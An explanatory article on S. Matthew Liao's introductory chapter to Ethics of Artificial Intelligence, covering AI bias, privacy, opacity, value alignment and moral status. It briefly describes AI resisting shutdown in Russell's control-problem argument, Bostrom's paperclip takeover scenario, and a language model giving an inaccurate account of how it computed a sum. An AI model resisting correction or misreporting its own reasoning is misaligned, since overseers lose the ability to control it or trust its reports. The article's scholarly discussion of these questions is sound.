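# S. Matthew Liao's "A Short Introduction to the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence"

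## What is the chapter, and what book does it introduce?

"A Short Introduction to the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" is the opening chapter of *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2020), a collection of essays edited by S. Matthew Liao, a philosopher at New York University (NYU). Liao also wrote the 42-page chapter, which surveys the moral problems that artificial intelligence (AI) raises. It covers both the near-term and long-term issues that writers on the subject often distinguish. Near-term issues come from AI systems that exist or soon will, and the usual examples are biased algorithms, loss of privacy and job loss. Long-term issues are the ones people expect from much more capable AI, such as the possibility that machines will outstrip people or deserve rights.

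This account of the chapter is based on Liao's later paper on AI in health care, whose section on machine learning draws on the chapter, and on three reviews of the book: Kaufman's *Resenha do livro Ethics of artificial intelligence, de Matthew Liao* (2021), Massaguer Gómez's *Reseña de Liao, M. (ed.), 2020, Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* and Symons's *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

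Liao describes his approach as one of "broad strokes" (p. 25, quoted in Symons), meant to bring out some central themes of the field. His main question, in Kaufman's reading, is how to build AI systems that are fair and do not accidentally produce biased results. He sorts present-day problems into those that arise because the technology works well and those that arise because it falls short. He also asks whether an AI could have moral status, meaning that its interests would count morally for its own sake. Some of these topics, such as privacy, have no essay of their own later in the book.

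Liao came to AI from bioethics. He directs NYU's Center for Bioethics and holds its Arthur Zitrin chair, and he studied politics at Princeton and then philosophy at Oxford, according to NYU's faculty page *S. Matthew Liao*. Much of his work concerns biomedical techniques that people could use on themselves or each other, such as erasing traumatic memories or taking pills that make parents more loving. His book *The Right to Be Loved* (2015) is about the rights of children. He had also dealt with questions of moral status in this work. In 2005, for example, he proposed a way to obtain embryonic stem cells that he thought even people who regard the embryo as a person could accept.

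### The 2016 conference

The volume grew partly out of a conference on the ethics of AI at NYU on October 14 and 15, 2016 (Liao 2020). Liao organised it with two philosophers of mind, Ned Block and David Chalmers. The NYU programme (2016) lists twenty-six speakers and panellists, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, and includes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman as a panellist.

Several of the talks focused on superintelligence and value alignment, two ideas that recur throughout the book. A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in all relevant cognitive domains. Value alignment means designing AI so that its goals and behaviour accord with human values.

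The speakers disagreed about how much to fear. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), opened with the political question of how governments and developers might steer advanced AI towards a good outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, held that who controls such a system does not matter until someone has solved alignment, and that avoiding arms races should take priority over almost everything else. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called for reorienting the whole field towards provably beneficial systems. Steve Petersen, a philosopher, was more hopeful. He argued that, on Bostrom's own premises, a superintelligence would have to learn what its final goals are, which means reasoning about them, and that reasoning about one's goals while respecting the goals of others is plausibly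 the same thing as ethical reasoning.

Other talks addressed more immediate issues. Peter Asaro asked whether it is ethical to let a weapon outside meaningful human control make the decision to kill. Vasant Dhar discussed the data that cars collect, which can help settle who is liable for an accident but also threatens drivers' privacy. John Basl and Ronald Sandler instead proposed committees to protect AI systems as research subjects, in case some turn out to have interests that matter.

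In 2016 AI was strong in narrow tasks. That year AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at the board game Go, and Kaufman stresses that it played moves nobody had played before. Software for classifying images and people was already in use. Driverless cars and drones were much discussed, and the journalist John Horgan lists them first among the "smart technologies" in his report from the conference, which Farber (2016) circulated as *report on "Ethics of AI"*. Companion robots existed only in basic form, and sex robots, according to Kate Devlin's abstract, were variations on mechanised dolls. Fluent chatbots were still some years away. Symons writes that the social effects of large language models, the technology behind these chatbots, were "barely perceptible" to the book's contributors.

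On its page for the conference it hosted, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness divided the ethical questions into three periods. Existing systems raise questions about privacy and bias. Systems of the near future, such as autonomous vehicles and weapons, raise questions about safety and responsibility. Long-term systems, such as artificial general intelligence (AI at the human level in all areas), raise questions about their own moral status.

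Fourteen of the book's thirty contributors appear on the programme. (Kaufman counts twelve, but her list of speakers leaves out Liao and the philosopher Peter Railton.) Two of the sessions, on building morality into machines and on the moral status of AI systems, clearly match the first and last parts of the book.

### Four parts, seventeen essays

Oxford University Press brought out the e-book in August 2020 and the hardback that October. After Liao's introduction come seventeen essays in four parts.

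Part I, "Building Ethics into Machines", has five chapters. Railton wants machines to acquire ethical sensitivity roughly as children do, from experience and from watching how others act and respond. Massaguer Gómez classes this as a bottom-up approach and contrasts it with the top-down proposal of Andrea Loreggia, Nicholas Mattei, Francesca Rossi and K. Brent Venable, who would fix a system's preferences and ethical priorities in advance and measure how far its choices depart from them. Frances Kamm writes about the trolley problem, the thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Philosophers and engineers like to apply it to self-driving cars, but Kamm thinks it fits them poorly, partly because the car makes no conscious decision at the critical moment, and she looks to the programmers for responsibility. Jean-François Bonnefon,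 Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan point out that any such scheme is limited in practice because people can decline to use a machine whose moral principles they dislike. The physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram proposes a symbolic language precise enough for computers to work with contracts and laws, and perhaps in time with a constitution for AIs.

The four essays of Part II, "The Near Future of Artificial Intelligence", each deal with a particular use or effect of the technology. Aaron James concedes that nobody knows whether automation will cause mass unemployment, but he thinks the risk is large enough to justify a basic income as a precaution. Asaro returns to autonomous weapons. He argues that even if engineers could stop them from hitting civilians and secure them against hackers, a machine cannot understand the value of a life, so its decision to kill a person would still offend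 against human dignity. Cathy O'Neil and Hanna Gunn offer designers the ethical matrix, a tool for taking into account the interests of everyone an algorithm affects. Devlin writes about sex robots and would move their design away from humanlike bodies.

Part III, "Long-Term Impact of Superintelligence", is the most speculative. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn ask what is distinctive about a world in which superintelligence is on its way, and use the answer to list considerations that policy should weigh more heavily than it otherwise would. They use the metaphor of a "vector field" because they recommend directions in which to move policy but leave the destination open. Russell discusses the control problem, which is how to build machines more powerful than people and still be sure they will do good. He proposes keeping the machine uncertain about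 what humans want, so that it has to keep learning from their behaviour. Such a machine has less reason to pursue a mistaken goal at all costs or to resist being switched off.

Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch describe eight areas of technical research on alignment, looking for methods that would work for both present systems and far more intelligent ones. Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor doubt that alignment is enough, because observing people shows what they prefer, which may be neither right nor just. They want machines to embody virtues as well. Petersen, who shares the goal of alignment, thinks that human values are too complex to program by hand but that a machine could learn them, and examines three obstacles to that learning.

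The last part, "Artificial Intelligence, Consciousness, and Moral Status", has three essays. Susan Schneider looks for tests that could tell a conscious machine from a "zombie", which behaves as if it were conscious but has no inner experience. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza discuss AIs that would deserve as much moral consideration as human beings, and argue that anyone who builds one should leave it free to have its own values. Liao closes the book with his theory of what gives a being moral status and what rights an AI might have.

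Only the titles of Parts II and III refer to a time period. Part I is named for a task and Part IV for a question. Leaving out the period makes sense for Part I, since a self-driving car needs some policy about harm now and a future general intelligence would need one too. It is more curious for Part IV, because the conference hosts had used moral status as their example of a long-term issue, yet it is in a separate part of the book from superintelligence.

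### The basic terms

In the health care paper, Liao defines AI broadly as getting machines to do things that require cognition when humans do them, such as thinking, learning, and solving problems. The definition depends only on the task, so it leaves open whether the machine itself thinks.

He then distinguishes two ways of building such machines. In the older approach, symbolic AI (also known as good old-fashioned AI), programmers write explicit if–then rules. For example, a junk-mail filter might move a message to the junk folder if it comes from an unknown sender and mentions a lottery prize. Anyone who wants to know why a message ended up there can find the rule responsible. In machine learning, an algorithm instead works out the relation between inputs and outputs from data.

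It can do so in three ways, which differ in what the data tell it. (The examples are illustrations and not Liao's.)

In supervised learning, a program is trained on data labeled with the right answers. For example, it might receive ten thousand messages that people have marked as junk or not junk, and adjust itself until its guesses mostly match those labels. It then classifies new messages. Its accuracy depends on whether the new messages resemble the old ones and whether people labeled the old ones correctly.

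Unsupervised learning doesn't use the marks. A program might cluster the same ten thousand messages by which words tend to occur together, and a person looking through the clusters might recognise receipts in one and newsletters in another. The program doesn't name the clusters, and some may not match any category a person would care about.

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The program, which researchers call an agent, acts, gets a reward if it succeeds or a penalty if it fails, and seeks the behaviour that earns the most reward over the long run. An agent learning Go might get only a final score, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, which makes it hard to work out which of its hundred or so moves deserve the credit or the blame.

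Engineers can combine deep learning with any of the three approaches on this list, so it is not a fourth. A deep learning system passes data through many layers of connected nodes, and each layer detects more abstract features than the one before. In a network for recognising photographs, the early layers might respond to edges, later ones to shapes such as a wheel, and the last to a whole car. Engineers don't specify these features. The network learns whichever ones help it predict well, and these may be features that no person would think of or could name.

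As Kaufman observes, most AI applications in use when the book appeared were of this kind, and they learned by finding correlations in very large data sets. Liao writes that with thousands or millions of connections acting on one another, not even the programmers can see what goes on inside. No one can look up a rule in these systems like the junk-mail rule about lottery prizes.

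## Which present-day problems does the chapter identify, and how does it sort them?

Liao sorts present-day problems into two groups, whose names translate roughly as "human vulnerabilities" and "machine learning vulnerabilities". Kaufman is the only reviewer who reports these names, and she gives them in Portuguese.

Human vulnerabilities arise because AI is so effective in some areas that people are exposed when they deal with it. The chapter gives four main examples. Companies can learn new things about people from their data and use that knowledge to steer their behaviour, which threatens whatever free will they have. Surveillance with facial recognition erodes privacy. Deepfakes, which imitate a real person's voice or image, make fake news more convincing. Faster, cheaper systems take over people's jobs.

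Machine learning vulnerabilities come from the limits of the technique. Kaufman picks out two: bias and the difficulty of explaining how a model reached its result.

The division matters because better engineering may fix machine learning vulnerabilities while making human vulnerabilities worse. For example, some software often fails to detect Black people's faces. Its developers probably trained it mostly on photographs of white people, according to an article by Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus (2020) in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. Training it on more varied photographs would help, but the police could then also track Black people more reliably. Kusner and Loftus similarly argue that making crime prediction software more accurate would leave many of the ethical concerns about policing unresolved.

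Some engineering does protect people from AI that works well. Symons's example is differential privacy, which adds calculated noise to data or to the results of an analysis. The noise hides individual details but preserves overall patterns, so even an attacker who knows a lot about someone can hardly tell whether that person's record is in the data set. This helps protect people whose data is used in published statistics, but it doesn't stop a camera from recognising someone in the street.

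### Four limits of machine learning

The section of Liao's health care paper that draws on the chapter lists four limits of machine learning. Liao adds that many of these limits are not unique to machine learning. The medical cases that follow come from the health care paper.

The first problem is that machine learning needs a lot of data to work well. This gives companies a reason to collect or buy personal information, even when doing so might violate people's right to privacy. Liao's main example is the Royal Free, a National Health Service (NHS) trust that runs public hospitals in London. It gave DeepMind the personal data of about 1.6 million patients, without properly informing them, to test a way of detecting acute kidney injury.

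Liao dates this to 2017, the year of the regulator's ruling, but the records were first shared on 18 November 2015, according to Powles and Hodson's *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (2017). They covered every admission, discharge and transfer over more than five years, including those of patients who had come in with broken bones and had never had a kidney test. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law in Britain, ruled that the trust had failed to comply with the law, according to WiredGov's *Royal Free* (2017). It did not fine the trust, the law firm A&O Shearman noted in *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017).

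The case is an imperfect example of Liao's point, because DeepMind said that its kidney app, Streams, used no machine learning. The app applied a formula that the NHS had already published to blood test results, so it did not need millions of records to learn from. But the agreement with the trust left DeepMind free to use AI on the data, and Powles and Hodson believe the company mainly wanted the partnership to provide data for machine learning research. If they are right, the case does show the incentive Liao describes.

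The High Court struck out a claim on behalf of all 1.6 million patients, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision. Mourby (2025) explains in *Private by default* that the High Court considered a hypothetical "lowest common denominator" patient and found that this patient had no reasonable expectation of privacy. Mourby thinks courts should presume that patients have this expectation whenever anybody uses their identifiable data for purposes other than their care.

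The second limit is that even a well-designed algorithm will make bad predictions if the data it learns from are inaccurate or leave people out. Liao cites a study in which programs that read chest X-rays did worse on patients whose gender was underrepresented in the training images. He suspects a similar problem with programs that detect skin cancer, because many of them learn mainly from data on light-skinned people.

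More images of the missing patients should help in both cases, but not with every kind of bias. Kaufman distinguishes data that fail to represent the population from data that represent it accurately, including its prejudices. If a company has long refused to promote women, a program trained on a complete record of its promotions will learn to predict that women won't be promoted.

The third limit is that the algorithm may be bad, even if the data are good. It may overfit and find a pattern where there is none. For example, a program that learns from fifty patients might link a disease to being born on a Tuesday, because four of the five who had it happened to be. It may also underfit and miss a pattern that is there. If an illness mostly strikes infants and the very old, a program that can only represent risk as rising or falling steadily with age will get the risk wrong for one of those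 groups. (Both examples are illustrations.) An algorithm can also give some features too much or too little weight, or leave out relevant ones.

Liao describes an algorithm that the Arkansas Department of Human Services began using in 2016 to decide how many hours of home care some disabled people should get. It coded cerebral palsy incorrectly and did not account for diabetes. The department drastically cut many people's hours, and several of those people ended up in hospital. A judge eventually ordered the department to stop using the algorithm.

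Liao discusses the fourth limit, opacity, at the greatest length. Another of his examples of a faulty algorithm deserves a close look first, because the original study has unusually good data.

### The hospital algorithm

Many US hospitals run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex health needs. The places are expensive, so hospitals use algorithms to choose who gets them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan found that when one widely used algorithm gave Black and White patients the same risk score, the Black patients were considerably sicker.

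The researchers had records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict the patient's total medical costs for the next year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

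The table gives some of the figures that Obermeyer and colleagues report.

| Patients compared | Measure | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the 97th percentile of risk | Active chronic conditions | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| At the median risk score | Costs in the following year | $4,995 | $5,147 |
| In the top 5% of risk | Costs in the following year | $34,059 | $35,541 |

As a prediction of costs, the score was about equally good for both groups. Statisticians call such a score calibrated. If R is the score and Y the outcome of interest, calibration across the two groups means that

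E[Y | R, White] = E[Y | R, Black],

or in words, that White and Black patients with the same score have the same outcome on average. This was roughly true when Y was cost. It was false when Y was health.

The reason is that hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, by an average of $1,801 a year for the same number of chronic conditions. If a White patient will cost $10,000 next year, a Black patient with as many conditions will cost about $8,200 on average. An algorithm that predicts both sums perfectly will still give the White patient the higher score. The researchers suggest several causes for the gap, including poverty, which makes it harder to get to a doctor even with insurance, and discrimination or mistrust between Black patients and their doctors.

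Obermeyer and colleagues estimated how much this mattered by simulating a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation used the patients' actual health, which no hospital knows in advance.

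A more realistic test was to train new algorithms on the same kind of data and change only what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The algorithm trained on chronic conditions was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Those it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the algorithm trained on cost.

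Doctors made the final enrollment decision for most patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from choosing at random among people with similar scores.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a remedy, as Chicago Booth reports in *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. A new version that predicted a combination of cost and health reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

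The algorithm predicted patients' costs well, and people treated its predictions as a measure of need. Liao writes that it "falsely concluded" that Black patients were healthier, but strictly it drew no conclusion about health. The fault was that someone chose the wrong thing to predict. This is usually called label bias, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* also uses that term for the case. Label bias differs from overfitting and underfitting, which make predictions worse, and predicting costs more accurately would not have helped here.

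### Does accuracy make explanation unnecessary?

Opacity is a problem of deep learning in particular. Liao imagines a system that predicts a 70% chance that a patient, Jay, has a tumour that will become malignant within five years. The system doesn't give the reasons, which are that Jay has had cancer before, is over 50 and has lower back pain. So the doctor can't tell Jay why the tumour is likely to become malignant, and neither of them can judge whether the prediction has a sound basis.

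Some people think this worry is overstated. They see a trade-off between accuracy and explanation, and think patients can do without an explanation if a system is accurate enough. Doctors already prescribe aspirin for pain and lithium for mood disorders without fully understanding why these drugs work.

Liao replies that we usually have some idea of what causes a medicine's effects. People knew that something in willow reduced fever and pain long before they knew about salicylic acid. Deep learning, in contrast, works through associations and cannot, "at least for now", track causal relations.

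Liao thinks this matters because of adversarial attacks, in which someone deliberately alters an input to make a model err. In one study, researchers changed a single pixel in a picture of a car, and a deep learning system classified it as a dog. Liao infers that such systems learn only superficial features and have no grasp of what a car is. Researchers have shown that similar attacks work on medical systems.

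The willow example does little to support his case. People who used willow knew that it worked but not how. A hospital could learn the same about a deep learning system by running a trial in which some doctors use the system and others don't, then comparing their patients' outcomes. If knowing that willow worked was good enough, it is hard to see why the result of such a trial would not be.

The argument from adversarial attacks is better, though it also proves less than Liao suggests. The one-pixel attack shows that the system relies on features people would ignore. Those features may still be useful, since a pattern no doctor would notice can predict a tumour. But the attack also shows that a system can do well on ordinary images and fail badly on slightly different ones, so a high score on a standard test is not enough to justify trusting it with patients. Testing it on a wider range of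 images would help, whether or not anyone can explain its answers.

Liao proposes "locking" many health care algorithms so that they always give the same output for the same input. They could still learn, but only in stages, with people checking each update before it takes effect. This would stop a system from getting worse while in use, but it wouldn't remove existing mistakes. For example, a locked system that mistakes the altered car for a dog will do so every time.

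Deep learning has since become somewhat less impenetrable. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an internal representation of Texas between the prompt and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced it with one of California, the model's answer changed to "Sacramento". However, they got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

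Unlike the system in the example about Jay, language models can also give reasons in words, but the same study found that these reasons can be wrong. When asked how it had added two numbers, the model described the method children learn at school, with a carried digit. It had actually estimated the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another. A doctor who received a fluent explanation of Jay's prediction would therefore still need some way to check it.

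The hospital algorithm is probably the best evidence for Liao's conclusion that accuracy is not enough, since its predictions were accurate and still did harm. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they had access to the algorithm's inputs, its target and the patients' later health. They stress that such access is rare, because companies usually keep these algorithms secret. They didn't need an explanation of any individual score, so for this kind of fault, opening a system to outside auditors may do more good than requiring an explanation for each patient.

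### Cases that fall in both groups

Privacy comes up under both of Liao's categories, human vulnerabilities and the limits of machine learning. In Kaufman's account, it is a human vulnerability because surveillance systems are good at recognising people. In the health care paper, it falls under the limits of machine learning because programs that need a lot of data give companies a reason to take that data.

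This is consistent if the division sorts causes of harm, whatever value they threaten. The two causes call for different responses. If AI systems could learn from far fewer records, hospitals would have less reason to hand over millions of them. The same advance might make surveillance worse, since a system could learn to recognise someone from a handful of photographs. Symons points out that AI can also use public sources to infer things about people that nobody could have worked out before, and asking permission to share medical records doesn't prevent that.

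The two causes often reinforce each other. As a possible example of the need for large amounts of data, Liao mentions that the drug maker GlaxoSmithKline bought exclusive rights to mine the genetic data of customers of the testing company 23andMe to discover drugs. But more effective mining can also reveal more about those customers, and about relatives who never took a test.

The hospital algorithm is harder to classify. Liao treats it as a failure of machine learning, which it was for a hospital that wants to find its sickest patients, but it worked well for an insurer that wants to predict next year's bills. Whether a problem counts as a machine learning vulnerability can therefore depend on what someone wanted the system to do, and the people who buy a system and the people it ranks may want different things.

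## What does Liao say about superintelligence, value alignment and the moral status of AI?

Massaguer Gómez writes that the chapter summarises nearly every issue AI raises, but neither he nor the other reviewers describe what Liao thinks about superintelligence there. Liao argues against value alignment in the health care paper. In a footnote to that paper, he refers readers to the chapter for the problems of encoding human values in an AI system, even values that most people consider ethical. He sets out his theory of moral status in the essay that closes the book.

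### Why it is hard to write values down

The same footnote cites "Runaround", a short story that Isaac Asimov published in 1942. Robots in the story follow three laws. They must not harm people or let them come to harm, they must obey orders unless that would break the first law, and they must protect themselves unless that would break either of the others. Two men on Mercury casually order a robot called Speedy to fetch some selenium. The area near the selenium pool is dangerous, and Speedy's makers gave it an unusually strong drive to protect itself because it was expensive. Speedy follows the order until it gets close to the pool, where self-protection drives it back, so it circles at the distance where the two balance. It doesn't know that the men will die without the selenium. One of them breaks the deadlock by putting himself in danger where the robot can see him.

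Each law is sensible and the laws are ranked by priority, but they fail because nobody foresaw how a weak command and a strengthened instinct would combine in that place.

A superintelligence with badly chosen goals could do far more damage. Massaguer Gómez retells Bostrom's example of a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips. It develops the technology to turn the whole world, including the people, into paperclips. Such examples have led many researchers to think AI should learn human values, because programmers can't write them all down.

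### The argument against value alignment

Liao takes his definition of value alignment from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. As Liao understands them, advocates of value alignment such as Russell want AI systems to learn the correct human values by observing human behaviour. They expect AI to outpace people soon and want to make sure it won't harm humanity.

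Liao doubts that human behaviour is a good source of values for AI, because human values vary widely and only some of them are good. Many people regard Mother Teresa as a moral exemplar, but some would choose racists instead, and no one should design an AI to share the values of those who would. He therefore proposes designing AI so that its goals and behaviour respect persons, or humanity, as ends in themselves. The phrase comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that one must never treat a person merely as a tool for one's own purposes.

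Liao uses his theory of human rights, the Fundamental Conditions Approach, to explain why this is a genuine ethical principle. He thinks a good life is one spent pursuing certain basic activities, such as close relationships, learning about the world, creative work and the appreciation of beauty. People differ in which of these they care about most, but any human being needs certain things to pursue them. These fundamental conditions include goods such as food and air, capacities such as the ability to think and to choose freely, and the social institutions people need to use those capacities.

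Liao argues that if a good life matters so much, then the things it requires must matter just as much, and people should have rights to those things because rights offer strong protection. Claims not based on rights can't normally override a right, so nobody may take one person's food merely because many others would each gain a little from it.

Respect for one's status as a person is among these conditions. Without it, others would be free to use a person as a mere means, and that person would lose control over the direction of their life. Liao explains the right to a fair trial similarly. People come into conflict as they pursue their own lives, and when they do, they need a guarantee of fair and equal treatment.

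Liao moves from doubting that AI can learn the right values by observing people to rejecting value alignment as a goal, but someone could accept the doubt and keep the goal. Liao himself says that advocates want AI to learn the *correct* human values. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) define values as what ought to be promoted, whatever people happen to do. On that definition, an aligned AI's values would include respect for persons. The disagreement is about whether observing people is enough to identify the correct values.

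### Does the objection apply to Russell?

Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that the usual way of building AI is unworkable. Engineers give a machine a fixed objective and leave it to find the means, but people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. A capable machine will then pursue the wrong objective and may defend itself against anyone who interferes. Russell would build machines on three principles instead:

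- The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
- At first it is uncertain what those preferences are.
- Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose that a robot is considering an action whose value to its owner is U, and that the owner knows U but the robot does not. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is E[U]. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it announces its plan and leaves the switch to the owner, the action goes ahead only when U is positive, so the expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. This is never worse than the alternatives:

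E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

For example, if the robot thinks there is a 60% chance the action is worth +10 and a 40% chance it is worth −10, acting at once has an expected value of 2 and leaving the choice to the owner has one of 6. A robot that was sure the action was good would gain nothing by waiting. The result also assumes that owners judge their own interests correctly, and the case for waiting gets weaker the more often they make mistakes.

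Liao's objection partly misses this design, because Russell's robot studies behaviour to learn what people want and doesn't copy what they do. If it saw a burglar break a window, it could infer that the burglar wanted money without learning to break windows. A participant in the forum discussion *Help Understanding Preferences And Evil* draws much the same distinction between adopting people's values and adopting their behaviour. Another participant agrees, but complains that Russell gives the impression that he has dealt with bad values when he has not.

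Russell acknowledges that when a machine's actions affect several people, it is an open question how the machine should weigh their interests, and he lists "the preferences of evil individuals" among the difficulties. Suppose nine residents of a village want to bar the tenth from its only clinic because of her race. Each of the nine would gain 2 units of satisfaction and she would lose 10. A machine that simply added up preferences would bar her, because 9 × 2 − 10 = 8. Learning the nine residents' wishes more accurately would only make the machine more confident in that decision. The economist John Harsanyi, whom Russell cites on this point, would leave malicious preferences out of the sum, but then someone has to decide which preferences are malicious. On Liao's view, the woman has a right to the conditions for basic health, and her neighbours' satisfaction can't outweigh it.

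Liao's principle would also help with another of Russell's open problems. People's preferences can change, so it might be easier for a machine to alter what they want than to provide it. Russell thinks social media algorithms already do something like this when they make users more predictable to get more clicks. Counting satisfied preferences doesn't show what is wrong with that, but if people have a right to direct their own lives, such manipulation is wrong even when they end up content.

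So the objection applies to treating the satisfaction of people's wants as the machine's only objective, but it does not defeat Russell's method of finding out what those wants are.

### Virtue and learned values

Other contributors to the book share Liao's distrust of observed behaviour. Wallach and Vallor (2020), in *Moral machines*, argue that the concepts alignment researchers favour, such as utility functions and agents' preferences, have no ethical significance in themselves. A utility function could represent a torturer's aims as easily as a nurse's. They conclude that AI at or above the human level can be safe and beneficial only if it embodies something like virtue or moral character. Massaguer Gómez adds that this would require the machine to perceive the physical world much as people do, including something like human bodily awareness. Wallach and Vallor don't expect such a machine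 soon. According to Kaufman, they accept that for decades engineers will keep designing AI for limited moral contexts, with testing and human oversight.

Symons finds it unclear how a machine learning model could embody a virtue. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) draws on Aristotle and proposes that machines learn by imitating moral exemplars. But this raises the same problem as Liao's example, since someone has to decide that Mother Teresa is an exemplar and the racist is not.

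According to Kaufman, Petersen defends alignment because he thinks people could create a superintelligence with values of its own, which might even exterminate them. But Petersen accepts much of Liao's premise. Symons notes that Petersen denies that anyone can settle what is right by describing how people in a particular time and place tend to act. If he is right, a machine can't learn values just by recording behaviour. It also has to reason about which values are worth having, as Petersen suggested at the 2016 conference. Liao's objection has little force against this kind of learning, although nobody can be sure that a machine's reasoning would lead it to respect people.

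### Could developers train an AI to respect persons?

Respect for persons rules out racism, which "human values" alone does not, but it is still a very broad principle. The Fundamental Conditions Approach makes it more definite. In the health care paper, Liao sorts medical algorithms by whether they operate inside the body and whether they make their own decisions. A smart pill that chooses which drug to release does both. It could threaten the patient's right to basic health by damaging vital processes. Putting it into the body also bears on the right to bodily integrity, and once it is working, people may be unable to stop it from making a bad decision. Liao thinks a program that helps a radiologist read scans raises none of these concerns, because it stays outside the body and a person makes the decision.

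But rights can conflict, much as Speedy's laws did. If a patient refuses a drug that would save her life, her right to basic health seems to favour releasing it, while her right to control her body favours withholding it. Doctors generally accept a competent patient's refusal. A developer who wanted the pill to do the same would have to specify what counts as a refusal and who is competent to make one. "Respect persons" doesn't specify either, so Liao's proposal faces the difficulty of encoding good values that he raises in his footnote.

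Developers in 2026 combine learning from human examples with values they have chosen. A language model first learns from huge amounts of text, and Symons remarks that letting an AI learn from the internet is likely to make it as vulgar and racist as many people are. Its developers then train it towards the conduct they want. Anthropic, for example, has written a "constitution" that describes how its model Claude should act and why. This approach answers part of Liao's objection, since developers aren't relying on the model to find good values by observing people at large. It also means that a company chooses the values, and Symons thinks such choices should be open to debate.

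In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that people would find it hard even to give sensible instructions to a superintelligence, because it would be so much more intelligent than they are. Similarly, ants might want people to leave their nest alone, but they could not say how that should affect the route of a motorway.

### Which AIs would have moral status?

If AI must respect persons, it matters whether some AIs could be persons too. According to Kaufman, Liao raises that question in the chapter. He returns to it in his closing essay, "The Moral Status and Rights of Artificial Intelligence", where he lists nine kinds of entity that might have moral status. They range from inanimate things such as rocks and works of art, through animals, fetuses and the dead, to extraterrestrials and artificial life-forms.

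Kaufman reports that Liao would grant moral status to AIs that are alive, conscious or sentient, which includes being able to feel pain and have desires. He would also grant it to AIs with the right "physical basis". (Her list ends with AIs that have copyright, which is probably a slip for AIs that hold rights.)

The idea of a physical basis seems to come from Liao's earlier work on human beings. In *The basis of human moral status*, Liao (2010) looked for a theory on which all human beings have rights, but which does not favour them simply for their species. Requiring the ability to act for moral reasons would exclude newborn babies, so Liao proposed that having the genetic basis for this ability, which he calls moral agency, is enough. Babies have that basis from the start. He thought a being made of other materials would also have rights if it had something that did the same job as the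 genes.

Kaufman's summary includes two cases in which a machine might inherit this basis from a human being. In brain emulation, a computer reproduces the workings of a brain. In the other case, a person gradually becomes an AI as artificial parts replace pieces of the brain. The theory is harder to apply to a language model, which can discuss morality fluently because it has learned from text. Someone who argues that the model has moral status would have to show that its network provides a basis for moral agency, or that the model is alive, conscious or sentient.

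Massaguer Gómez reports that, on the last page of the essay, Liao is willing to call AIs "alive" if they really are moral agents and can feel, want, suffer and reason. Massaguer Gómez considers this an enormous conceptual step because it allows for life outside biology.

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, defend the rights of some possible AIs without choosing a single basis for moral status. They argue that if one being deserves more consideration than another, there must be a relevant difference between them. Some possible AIs would not differ from human beings in any relevant way, so they would deserve similar consideration. The argument is hard to reject for a perfect emulation of a person, but it is little help with AIs that resemble people in only some ways.

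Theories of moral status disagree most about those AIs. *AI As a Moral Right-Holder* argues that only beings with interests or well-being can have rights, and concludes that current AI systems have no rights. Sentience Institute's *What Would Qualify an Artificial Intelligence for Moral Standing?* argues that some AIs that cannot feel should also have moral standing. People may have to act before anyone settles the matter. *Moral consideration for AI systems by 2030* (2023) argues that some systems should receive moral consideration by 2030, because a realistic chance of consciousness is enough to require it.

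### Rights for artificial minds

Liao thinks an AI with moral status would share some rights with human beings, including rights to life, liberty and equal protection. It would also have rights that reflect its own nature. Kaufman's example is the right to control its subjective rate of time, or how fast time seems to pass for it.

A mind on a computer could run at many speeds. If it ran a thousand times faster than a human brain, an hour of pain would seem to last about six weeks, and a year of solitude would seem like a thousand years. If it ran a thousand times slower, its human friends could grow old and die within what felt to it like a few weeks. Bostrom and Yudkowsky say in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that when the length of an experience matters morally, the relevant length is how long it seems to the one who has it.

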